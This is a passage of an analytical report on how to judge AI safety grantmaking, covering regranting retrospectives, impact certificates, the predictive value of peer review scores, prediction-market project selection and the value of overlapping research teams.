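When Manifund (2026) asked donors for another round of regranting money, it listed six successes and argued that a few of them could prove the program's value. Timaeus is listed first, and the others include early grants to Neuronpedia and to Joseph Bloom, who released SAELens, and $190,000 for the WMDP benchmark. The evidence for some of the successes is that other people used the work, while for others it is largely that the organization grew or raised more money.

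The argument is partly right. If one grant produced more value than the whole program cost, the program was worth funding even if other grants failed harmlessly. But a donor deciding whether to fund the next round wants to know how well the regrantors choose grants, and a list of successful ones is weak evidence of that.

Suppose a funder makes 40 grants of $130,000 each, for a total of $5.2 million. Each grant has a 1% chance of being worth 50 times its cost and is otherwise worth nothing. On average, this funder loses half its money. But the chance that at least one grant succeeds is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and a single success is worth $6.5 million, more than the entire budget. About a third of such funders could therefore truthfully say that one grant had paid for everything, and these funders are the most likely to publish a retrospective.

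Choosing the grant with the highest estimated value also tends to exaggerate its value, since any estimate contains errors and the highest is more likely than the rest to be too high. Manifund's calculation is especially prone to this error because it is based on the largest AI safety grant that Coefficient Giving has ever made.

Manifund has also written about grants it liked less. Richardson paired three favorites with three that he thought weren't a good fit for regranting:

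- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark. The public proposal contained very little information, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Donors who wanted to support his organization could have given to it directly.
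- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on risk management. Richardson thought it might be growing faster than its leaders could handle.

These three grants totaled $550,000, nearly three times the $189,200 that went to the favorites, but none of them was a failed research project. Richardson mostly objected to how the regrantors had used the program, and he could have raised those objections on the day of the award. The publication, AI Frontiers, had been running for only two weeks. Hendrycks disputed its inclusion and suggested that his grant for WMDP would be a better test, since enough time had passed to judge that project. Manifund's readers don't know how many of its research grants produced nothing.

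### Impact certificates and retroactive prizes

Some funders have tried to build hindsight into the payment itself. In an impact market, as Astral Codex Ten (2023) explained, investors take the risk of backing projects early and charitable foundations pay only for those that worked. It goes as follows:

1. A funder announces that it will pay for good results in some field at a later date.
2. A project's founders offer shares in an impact certificate, which represents the credit for whatever the project achieves.
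3. Investors buy some of the shares, and their money pays for the work.
4. At the end of the period, judges decide what the results are worth.
5. The funder buys the certificate at that price, and the shareholders divide the money.

Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold Markets tried this in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. Investors backed 18 of them. One was a forecasting tournament for students, in which an organizer kept 22% of the shares and the largest investor paid $3,306 for 66%. Six months later, the final offer for the whole certificate was $9,200, of which the investor's share was $6,072 and the organizer's was $2,024.

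Most investors did worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, five judges valued each project, and the median of their figures set the price. At those prices, the only profitable project was a university course on rationality and effective altruism, which an investor had bought outright for $300 and the judges valued at $7,500. Alexander and his partner then raised their offers for two others they particularly liked, including the student tournament, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Overall, investors spent $33,220 on projects the judges valued at $21,125 to $31,125.

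One unusual project makes the total look worse than it should. The project received $8,000 to subsidize real-money prediction markets, and the judges saw little need for it. One of the organizers pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that $7,400 of that came from a member of the founder's family. Without that money, investors spent about $26,000, which is within the range the judges thought the results were worth.

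The judges disagreed even with hindsight. One valued an unfinished project to build an impact market in India at $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects together. The median valuation was $1,000. Alexander acknowledged that the judges had ended up predicting the project's future, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. A research agenda would often be similarly unfinished after six months, or even after three years.

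Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10, and such markets have stayed small. In the next, larger round, Manifund (2024) offered more than 50 proposals, with five possible buyers a year later, and investors could only give their payouts to charity. But a Manifund staff member recounts in *What happened to impact markets?* that at a conference on the future of AI, nobody signed up for a session on what should come next. The staff member still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale, but concluded that small trials aren't worth the complication. People with the skills of a good early investor are scarce, and ordinary companies can already sell shares under well-understood laws.

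The buyers are a bigger obstacle, because investors need to trust that somebody will pay years later and to guess what that person will value. With only one buyer, they are betting on that buyer's taste and will want extra profit for the risk. One participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion argued that having many buyers would solve this, because their different tastes would average out. Another noted that an early payout date steers money towards projects that show results quickly, which is a bad fit for research on long-term risks. Tax rules also favour donating over investing, since an ordinary donation is often deductible and an investment isn't.

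A market in certificates would also tend to overpay for safety agendas that might make AI either much safer or more dangerous. A certificate can't be worth less than zero, so investors lose no more on a project that does serious harm than on one that achieves nothing.

### What a sound review would look like

Rough hindsight seems better than none when a review covers every grant and the reviewer admits what they don't know. Sempere's short searches at least distinguished projects that had produced something from those that apparently hadn't. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* wanted more outside evaluations, even if they only noted whether there was evidence that a project had happened. The argument is less convincing for a list of successes, which can make a funder more confident but no better informed.

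A reviewer could spend an hour on every grant, then look closely at all those that might have been very valuable or harmful, along with a random sample of the rest to find out how often the quick check was wrong. Reviewing only a random tenth of the grants would miss the most valuable one nine times out of ten, which matters if value is skewed. Manifund's *Announcing Trace* introduced a free public database of AI safety grants, searchable by funder, which makes the quick check easier. Where the results remain unknown, the review should give a range, such as the 48 to 74% in Sempere's case.

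When it makes a grant, the funder should write down what would count as success and how likely it thinks that is. Reviewers then don't have to guess what the funder expected, and the funder can't call a grant a long shot only after it fails. In FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, for example, success for several organizations requires two qualifying institutions to publicly cite or adopt new work by the end of 2028. Public adoption is easy to verify, but according to the forecasts, many organizations already use tools from one group, Transluce, in private. A reviewer with access to confidential evidence could count that use as well.

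The criteria should keep research results, uptake and later funding separate, because a team can raise $10 million without learning anything. Even without a market, reviewers could capture very large differences between grants by borrowing the certificate judges' question and stating how many dollars they would now pay for the results.

The graders should come from outside the funder and have no stake in the grantees. In the 2023 trial, one person was an investor in a project, one of its judges and one of the people paying for the results. This did little harm in a small trial that mostly gave money away, but a review used to decide which regrantors get larger budgets would need stricter rules. At least two graders should assess each important grant separately, since graders can disagree even with hindsight.

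This doesn't cost much. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants* proposed spending 2% of grant funds on outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then spend $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person for four to six months. At the same rate, Manifund would have spent $104,000 to review its $5.2 million, less than it gave to Timaeus.

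Protecting grantees' privacy is harder than funding the reviews. Funders could ask for consent to an evaluation in the original grant agreement, send each grantee a draft to correct, and publish totals covering all grantees, with individual grades only for those who agree. That would protect people whose reasonable bets failed and still let donors see how many bets failed.

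## Do early judgements predict later value?

A panel can grade an agenda before the team has spent any money, but the grade is useful only if it helps predict how the research turns out. People who prefer to wait for later use or a funder's review suspect that such grades are weak predictors. Predictive validity is how well early scores predict later value. Researchers usually measure it as a correlation, which is 0 when the scores are no guide to later value and 1 when they are a perfect guide. If scores and values both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher-scored of two randomly chosen teams will turn out better 60% of the time.

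The evidence comes mostly from medical grants, machine learning papers and short research projects. Nobody seems to have followed a large set of AI safety agendas from first score to final result.

### The missing rejected projects

Funders rarely find out what their rejected applicants would have achieved, and this makes review scores look less predictive than they are. Height is a big advantage in basketball, but it's a poor guide to who does best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Funded projects similarly tend to have good scores, so a study of them compares projects whose scores differ little.

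If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of the funded projects' scores divided by the spread of everyone's, then:

correlation among funded projects = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a funder accepts the top 20% of applications by score, the standard deviation of scores among accepted applications is about 0.47 times that among all applications (u = 0.47). A correlation of 0.3 between score and later value then shrinks to 0.15 among the accepted applications. UK AISI funded 60 of more than 800 applications. If it had chosen them by a single score, a correlation of 0.3 would have shrunk to about 0.12 among the funded applications.

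Tracing the rejected projects only partly solves this. If one of them achieved little, the reviewers may have been right about it, or it may have failed for lack of money. A funder could distinguish between these explanations by funding a few randomly chosen low-scoring proposals, but few would want to justify that to their donors.

### One set of grants, two conclusions

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each grant application a percentile rank, where lower is better. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied about 137,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, past grants and institutions. A score ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. In Science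 News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Lars Lefgren, another economist, took this as good news that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion about the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. The scores would correctly rank a grant from the more cited half above one from the less cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

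The two results are compatible. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. That difference matters to a funder making thousands of grants, because luck averages out and the extra citations come at no extra cost, but someone choosing between two grants would hardly notice it.

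Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award, though citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Li and Agha avoid most of that problem by comparing grants within each year. Leaving out applications with weaker scores lowers the correlation. Li and Agha's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.09, which would be about 0.19 across all applicants under the bell-curve formula above. That is still weak, and the correction assumes that scores predict results in the same way among unfunded applications.

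Reviewers' scores seem to predict later value better at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, though scores from 3 to 20 barely predicted which grants would earn more. Li and Agha found that grants scored near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants scored near 10. That difference is about as large as the average number of such papers per grant. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery or according to the funder's priorities.

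### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Reviewers of a finished paper should have an easier job, since they can see the results. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment with duplicate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they checked how often other researchers had cited the papers, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate.

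| What they compared with later citations | Papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality score | 680 rejected | 0.22 |
| Reviewers' answer about likely impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewers' confidence in their review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

The correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22 among rejected papers but indistinguishable from zero among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference between the correlations could come from the narrower range of scores among accepted papers. But if the scores were equally informative throughout, the narrower range would lower the correlation only to about 0.15, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

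The reviewers' confidence predicted later citations better than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite. The panel still missed some major successes, including a rejected paper that ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, far higher than any correlation with citations in the table. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

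### What happens when people carry out an idea

A new agenda is closer to an idea than to a paper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and then received an idea at random. They could improve the experiments but not substantially change the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from scored the papers from 1 to 10.

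| | Score for the idea | Score after the work | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher beforehand but lost about two points. The human ideas lost 0.6 and finished ahead, although the final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The main finding for a panel, shown in the last column, is that early scores barely predicted which ideas would score well later.

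The samples are small enough that either figure is consistent with a true correlation of 0.3. Unreliable scores also make correlations look weaker than they are. If the average scores before and after the work each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

Si and colleagues also looked at why the scores had changed. Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that a method would work and found that prospect exciting. Reviewers of the papers could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, weak experiments and high computing costs that the first group had almost entirely overlooked. One AI proposal impressed reviewers with a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained about the lack of human judges. Similar substitutions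 happened in six of the AI projects, but excluding those didn't change the overall result.

A panel could therefore ask for a budget, a list of the comparisons the team will run, and the result that would make the team give up. This would help less with a multi-year agenda, because a good team changes its methods when they fail. The experiment was designed to limit such changes.

### Predicting which method wins

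*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested expert predictions that had a clear right answer. Experts read descriptions of two methods and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs in their own area of language research, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same test, so this figure is probably too high.

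They also built an AI system by training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and giving it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models of the time, without this training, did no better than chance. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the trained system scored 63.6%, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

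*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a model much smaller than GPT-5, trained on benchmark results, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. So the judgement seems learnable when there are thousands of past cases with known winners.

We don't have thousands of pairs of AI safety agendas for which we know which one did better. The pairs in these tests also shared a goal and a way of measuring success, while a panel may have to compare a team that protects model weights with one that studies how networks learn. A trained model might help a team choose between two methods for detecting sabotage, but it can't learn from benchmark results whether detecting sabotage is more important than another problem.

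### How to use a weak score

Suppose that a panel's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later value. That is optimistic given the results for ideas, but plausible for a careful panel that also considers a team's record. The best estimate of a team's value is then closer to the average than its score is:

expected value = 0.3 × score

With a correlation of 0.3 between rating and later value, a team rated two standard deviations above average should be expected to lie only 0.6 standard deviations above average in later value. That estimate has considerable uncertainty, because the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.95 (√(1 − 0.3²)). The team still has about a 26% chance of being worse than average.

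For a program ranking ten teams, the approximate chances are as follows:

| | By chance | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked team is better than the second | 50% | 55% |
| The top-ranked team is better than the last | 50% | 75% |
| The top-ranked team is the best of the ten | 10% | 20% |
| The best team is in the top three | 30% | 49% |
| The best team is in the top five | 50% | 70% |
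| The best team is in the bottom three | 30% | 14% |

A published ranking from first to tenth would suggest far more precision than the scores can support. Three broad groups would better reflect how imprecise the scores are, but even those would contain many mistakes.

Dropping the lowest-ranked team is fairly safe, because it has only a 3 or 4% chance of being the best. Dropping the bottom three is riskier, since the program would lose its best team about one time in seven. The panel should also look at why a team scored badly, because it can reject a plan that repeats a published experiment more confidently than one that two reviewers found unpromising.

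Finding the best team is much harder. A program that funded only the top-ranked team would miss the best one four times out of five. If a few agendas account for most of the value, it makes more sense to fund several teams and grade them again after a year, when they have some results. Simply averaging the ratings makes the best team even harder to find, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments*.

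Scores that predict weakly can still be useful when value is skewed. Suppose each additional standard deviation makes a team five times as valuable, and the correlation of 0.3 applies on that scale. A team rated two standard deviations above average would then have an expected value 2.6 times (5^0.6) that of a team with an average rating. So a funder can reasonably give high-scoring teams more money while expecting many of them to disappoint.

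### Choosing something to predict

All these correlations depend on the later standard. If the standard is noisy, a good panel can look mediocre. For example, if a panel's scores correlate with real value at 0.6 and citations do so at 0.5, the scores will correlate with citations at only 0.3, provided the errors are unrelated.

A bad panel can look good when the measure used to check its predictions has similar errors. A panel that favors fashionable topics will predict citations quite well, and also later grants if the funders read its reports or share its tastes. Better measures would be harder for the original judges to influence. New reviewers could score the results without seeing the early grades, as Si and colleagues' reviewers did. Evaluators could also check whether an outside organization had changed something expensive because of the work.

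FutureSearch's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* takes the second approach. An AI system made forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July 2026. Each forecast is about whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented action that takes significant resources and relies on the project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, two leading AI developers or government safety institutes would have to document using its tools in official evaluations, not just cite them in passing.

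FutureSearch's system also estimated how much a donation would change the chance of success. It gave Transluce a 21% chance if the donor gave nothing and 31% if the donor gave the full $1.96 million requested. For Timaeus, the figures were 46% and 49%, so according to the forecast, most of the expected success didn't depend on the donation. A high probability of success is therefore a poor reason to donate unless the donation raises it.

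The outcomes aren't equally valuable, so nobody can rank the organizations by probability alone. ControlAI's outcome requires 250 parliamentarians to support its campaign statements, while Timaeus's requires two research groups to use or extend its methods. The wording of the outcomes also matters. In its forecast for AI Digest, FutureSearch said the greatest uncertainty was how strictly someone would interpret the criteria.

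### Milestones that a team states in advance

A program could ask each team to write its own milestones before it starts. "Make progress on detecting deception" would be impossible to grade. A better milestone might be that, within 18 months, the team can detect hidden goals in at least eight of ten models that another group trained to conceal them, while wrongly flagging no more than one of ten ordinary models. The other group could then run the test, and graders wouldn't need to decide whether the research felt promising.

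Teams might choose milestones that they are sure to reach. To discourage this, the panel could estimate, before the work begins, each milestone's probability and its value if achieved. A milestone with a 90% chance of success and a value of 1 has an expected value of 0.9. One with a 20% chance and a value of 10 has an expected value of 2, so it is the better bet even though the team will probably fail to reach it. The values would still be matters of opinion, but the panel would have kept them separate from its predictions, which someone can check.

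This would also let the program score its reviewers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a milestone an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the team succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while always answering 50% gives 0.25. After a few dozen milestones, the program would have some idea which reviewers were worth listening to, years before it knew which agendas had reduced any risk.

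Teams need to be able to change their milestones, since dropping a bad idea early is often the right decision. They could publish the old and new milestones with the reason for the switch, and graders could judge whether new evidence justified the change. Graders should also decide in advance how much a clear negative answer would be worth.

### Letting a market choose

Prediction markets are another way to collect early judgements. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if something happens, so the price works as a rough probability. According to Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything*, in 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that uses such markets to choose policies.

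Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used this method to choose projects for MARS 4.0, a research training program in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes nine proposals in three groups. Traders bet on how each project would do if Geodesic selected it, and Geodesic chose the project with the best forecast in each group. The winners included a study of whether models that pretend to be aligned during training keep their original goals. Geodesic canceled the trades on the other six.

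The forecasts covered five outcomes:

- a post on the forum LessWrong with at least 50 upvotes
- 150 upvotes, if the team wrote a post
- a paper online within nine months
- acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, if there was a paper
- at least ten citations within a year, if there was a paper

Geodesic didn't claim these were the best measures of research. They reward attention and publication, so an accurate market would mostly predict which projects would become popular.

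One trader also noticed a problem with averaging the forecasts. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of being accepted and a 50% chance of getting ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. The three forecasts average 60% for A and about 73% for B, so B wins, even though A's overall chance of getting a paper accepted is 40%, twice B's. Geodesic confirmed that B would win, but thought such cases were unlikely and wanted a calculation that traders could do at a glance.

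Geodesic canceled the trades on the projects it didn't choose, so the market can't show whether they would have done better. Choosing a few projects at random would help. Prices can also be misleading when people treat them only as advice. A project might have a high price because traders think Geodesic would select it only after learning something good about it. A commenter on *quick proposal futarchy regrantor using manifund please* argued that classic futarchy avoids this problem because the prices determine the decision.

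Markets on whole agendas also face the problem of finding a later standard to judge against. In *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved...*, the Manifold user tailcalled promised to judge after four years whether that agenda had produced any important results, probably with advice from researchers who included the agenda's founder. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?*, the market's creator called the criteria subjective and promised not to bet. That market resolved to "no". Traders in both markets were partly predicting one person's opinion. A market on a test that another group will run, with a pass mark fixed beforehand, would depend less on such an opinion.

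## When a second team on the same question adds value

A team can reach every milestone it set and still add little if another team was about to get the same result. One worry about training more research leads is that this will happen often, because new leads tend to start from the agendas they learned as fellows. Overlap, the degree to which a new agenda shares its question and methods with existing work, can waste money and researchers' time. It can also be useful, depending on why the teams overlap and which mistakes they might share.

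### Repetition, replication, rivalry and races

Teams repeat earlier work by accident when they don't know about it. If a company has found that a monitoring method fails and kept the result private, a new team may spend a year finding out the same thing. The team learns something, but the field gains very little.

In a deliberate replication, a team repeats an experiment to find out whether the original result was right. Peer reviewers can check that an experiment was well designed, but *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) points out that they don't rerun it. Romero cites a project in which only about 39% of published psychology findings replicated, and an attempt by the biotechnology company Amgen to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, of which 11% could be replicated. The cancer papers that failed to replicate had roughly as many citations as those that succeeded, so citation counts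 are a poor substitute for replication.

Suppose ten teams are each about to spend a year building on a result that has a 50% chance of being true. A replication would succeed 80% of the time if the result is true and 5% if it is false. If the teams drop the result whenever the replication fails, on average they avoid 4.75 wasted team-years (10 × 0.5 × 0.95) and lose one useful team-year (10 × 0.5 × 0.2). That makes a replication that takes a few months well worth doing. It would be less useful if the replicators reused the original code and data, because, as Romero notes, two teams with the same faulty instruments can agree on a false result.

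A second team can also add value by trying a different method. To find out whether a model is hiding its goals, one team might study its internal activity while another tests its behavior. If the internal activity turns out to be too hard to interpret, the field still has the behavioral tests.

Finally, teams may pursue the same result by the same method, each hoping to publish first. The loser's work then matters mostly as confirmation, and even the winner may have produced the result only a little sooner than someone else would have. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) quotes the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick hadn't found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have done so soon.

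### What the fifth team adds

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that parallel research needn't be wasteful, because nobody knows in advance which project will work. A simple model shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Let solving a problem be worth 1, however many teams solve it, and let each team succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The nth team changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the earlier teams fail:

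marginal value of the nth team = p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.2, the first team adds 0.20 and the fifth adds 0.082.

Now suppose that all the teams rely on the same premise, which has probability q of being true. If it is true, each team succeeds with probability s. If it is false, they all fail.

marginal value of the nth team = q × s × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹

With q = 0.5 and s = 0.4, each team alone still has a 20% chance of success, but later teams add much less.

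| Team | Independent teams | Teams with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Second | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Third | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Fourth | 0.102 | 0.043 |
| Fifth | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| All five | 0.672 | 0.461 |

The fifth team with a shared premise adds less than a third as much to the chance of success as the fifth independent team, and even a hundred teams with that premise couldn't raise the chance above 50%. A panel that grades each proposal separately would miss this difference, because it would give all ten teams in the table the same score.

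The fifth team's money may therefore be best spent on a project that is less likely to succeed but rests on a different premise. After four teams have tried the shared premise, there is a 56% chance that the problem remains unsolved. A fifth team with an unrelated premise and the same 20% chance of success would raise the chance of a solution by 11.3 percentage points, more than four times as much as another team like the first four. Even with only a 5% chance of success, the team with the unrelated premise would add slightly more than another team like the first four.

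A fifth team can still be worth funding if the problem is important enough. If solving the problem is worth 30 units, a fifth team with the shared premise adds about 0.78 units, while the first team on a problem worth 1 unit adds 0.20. So a program shouldn't reject a team just because many others are working on the same problem.

The model also leaves out speed. Suppose two independent teams each have a 2% chance per month of finding a solution. One team would take 50 months on average, and both would take about 25. If developers need a safeguard before they release a particular system, finding one two years earlier could be most of the second team's value.

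### Shared topics and shared assumptions

Teams that work on the same topic may have quite different reasons to expect success, and those on different topics may share assumptions. For example, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual map of the field, has an *Inference-time* page (2025) that covers steering, which changes a model's internal activity or output probabilities as it runs, without altering its weights. Its *Inoculation prompting* page (2025) covers a training method in which researchers prompt a model to misbehave mildly so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally.

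The two pages list the same assumptions word for word, including that deceiving people is hard for models without practice, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that alignment is a "superficial feature". If one of these assumptions is badly wrong, both methods could fail for the same reason. However, the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, which may partly explain the repeated list, and researchers on either topic might not accept all of it.

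Steering and inoculation prompting could each solve a different part of the problem, so success with one wouldn't make the other redundant. The formula for competing teams therefore doesn't apply directly. But a funder that backs both is less diversified than the topics suggest.

However, Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research sometimes only one approach is right, and nobody knows which. If exactly one of five equally likely methods can work, and a competent team using it would be sure to succeed, then the fifth team adds a full 0.20 to the chance of success, as long as it takes the method that nobody else has tried.

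### How ambition divides the labor

Usually nobody assigns researchers to methods, so philosophers have asked how a scientific community could end up with a sensible mix of methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. If they all choose the more promising method, nobody tries the other, which may be the one that works.

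Kitcher suggested, surprisingly, that selfish chemists might do better. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has the same chance of winning it. A popular method then becomes less attractive because more people are competing for the same prize. Some chemists will switch to the less promising method, where they have fewer rivals.

In one version of his model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, k measures how quickly extra workers help, and at most one method can work. Take 20 chemists, k = 0.5, and values of p of 0.6 and 0.3:

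- If all 20 use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success.
- If they compete for the prize, 14 settle on the better method and 6 on the other, for a chance of 88%.
- The best possible split is 11 and 9, for a chance of 89%.

Competition works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. A single chemist who switches to it then gains nothing, so everyone may stay with their current method. Kitcher observed that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. This is a reason to train research leads as well as individual researchers, since a lead who recruits five people can start work on a neglected method that none of them would have tried alone.

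Kitcher admitted that he had idealized a great deal, since his chemists know each method's odds of success and how many people are using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found in simulations that scientists no longer divide their labor optimally when they have limited information about other people's projects or about which projects are likely to succeed. Both conditions are common in AI safety, where companies keep some of their work private and experts disagree about most agendas.

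### Rewards for being first

Scientists usually give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. Michael Strevens defended this custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that society often gets all the benefit from the first discovery and none from the second. Rewarding only the first program to succeed draws more people to the most promising programs than rewarding every program for its expected contribution, while still leaving some reason to join the others.

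Romero objects that a second result is worthless only if the first one is right. Scientists get credit when they publish, before anyone has repeated the work, which encourages new discoveries but discourages people from checking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further problems that other researchers found in simulations. Well-connected scientists can get more credit for a simultaneous discovery than less connected ones, and competition to be first can push scientists towards smaller samples and less reliable results.

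Dasgupta and Maskin were more critical of competition, concluding that rivals choose projects that are too similar. If one team moves to a more unusual approach, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society benefits from this, but the team that moved gets no reward for its rival's success. In the example of the 20 chemists, competition does much better than having everyone use one method, but it still puts too many people on the favorite method. So Kitcher's optimism about ambition is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's criticism.

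Dasgupta and Maskin considered only two equally capable teams and assumed the winner takes everything. In AI safety, funders mostly pay before the results are known, and a team that loses a race can still find work. That weakens the incentive they described, but new teams have other reasons to stay close to an established agenda, including easier access to advice, reviewers who understand the work, and jobs if the team fails. A funder could offset this by paying somewhat more for an approach that would still work if the popular one failed.

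### Keeping a weaker approach alive

Kevin Zollman studied how communities can abandon a good approach too early. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his simulations, in which researchers choose between a treatment that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1%. Each researcher tests whichever looks better and shares the results with some of the others. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections learn more slowly but are more often right in the end.

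In 2010 Zollman argued that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that people explore different approaches long enough to test them properly, then agree on the best. He found that either limited communication or stubborn researchers could produce this diversity, but that both together kept the disagreement going for too long.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. Some narrow questions in AI safety may meet those conditions, but that would be a weak basis for telling teams to hide their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later simulations in which fully connected groups did better than less connected ones when researchers were a little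 slower to abandon their current theory or sometimes got information about the alternative.

Zollman's main historical example is also much less convincing now. He blamed a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, for persuading doctors to give up the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analyzed publications from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Earlier bacterial studies had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work.

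That history supports a more modest policy. A funder can support one or two teams on an unpopular approach for a fixed period, let them see everyone's results, and agree with them beforehand on what evidence would end the funding. This keeps the approach available without requiring anyone to be uninformed or unreasonable.

### Measuring overlap

An expert map of the field is the easiest place to start. The Shallow Review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* page (2025) describes research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It explains why the work might help, lists some of the people involved and recent papers, and estimates 2 to 20 full-time staff. A new team could find its closest neighbors there in a few minutes, but the staff estimate is too wide to show much about how crowded the topic is.

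Counting agendas has a similar problem. The Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* page (2025) lists 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that could address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction or shutdown. The group of 6 could still contain more distinct ideas, because twenty of the 24 might be variations on one idea.

Maps also depend on who draws them. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) warns that it is probably biased towards familiar areas and leaves out some important topics. Two agendas can share a category on one map and not on another. Public maps also omit projects that companies haven't announced.

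Software can compare the texts of agendas directly. It turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

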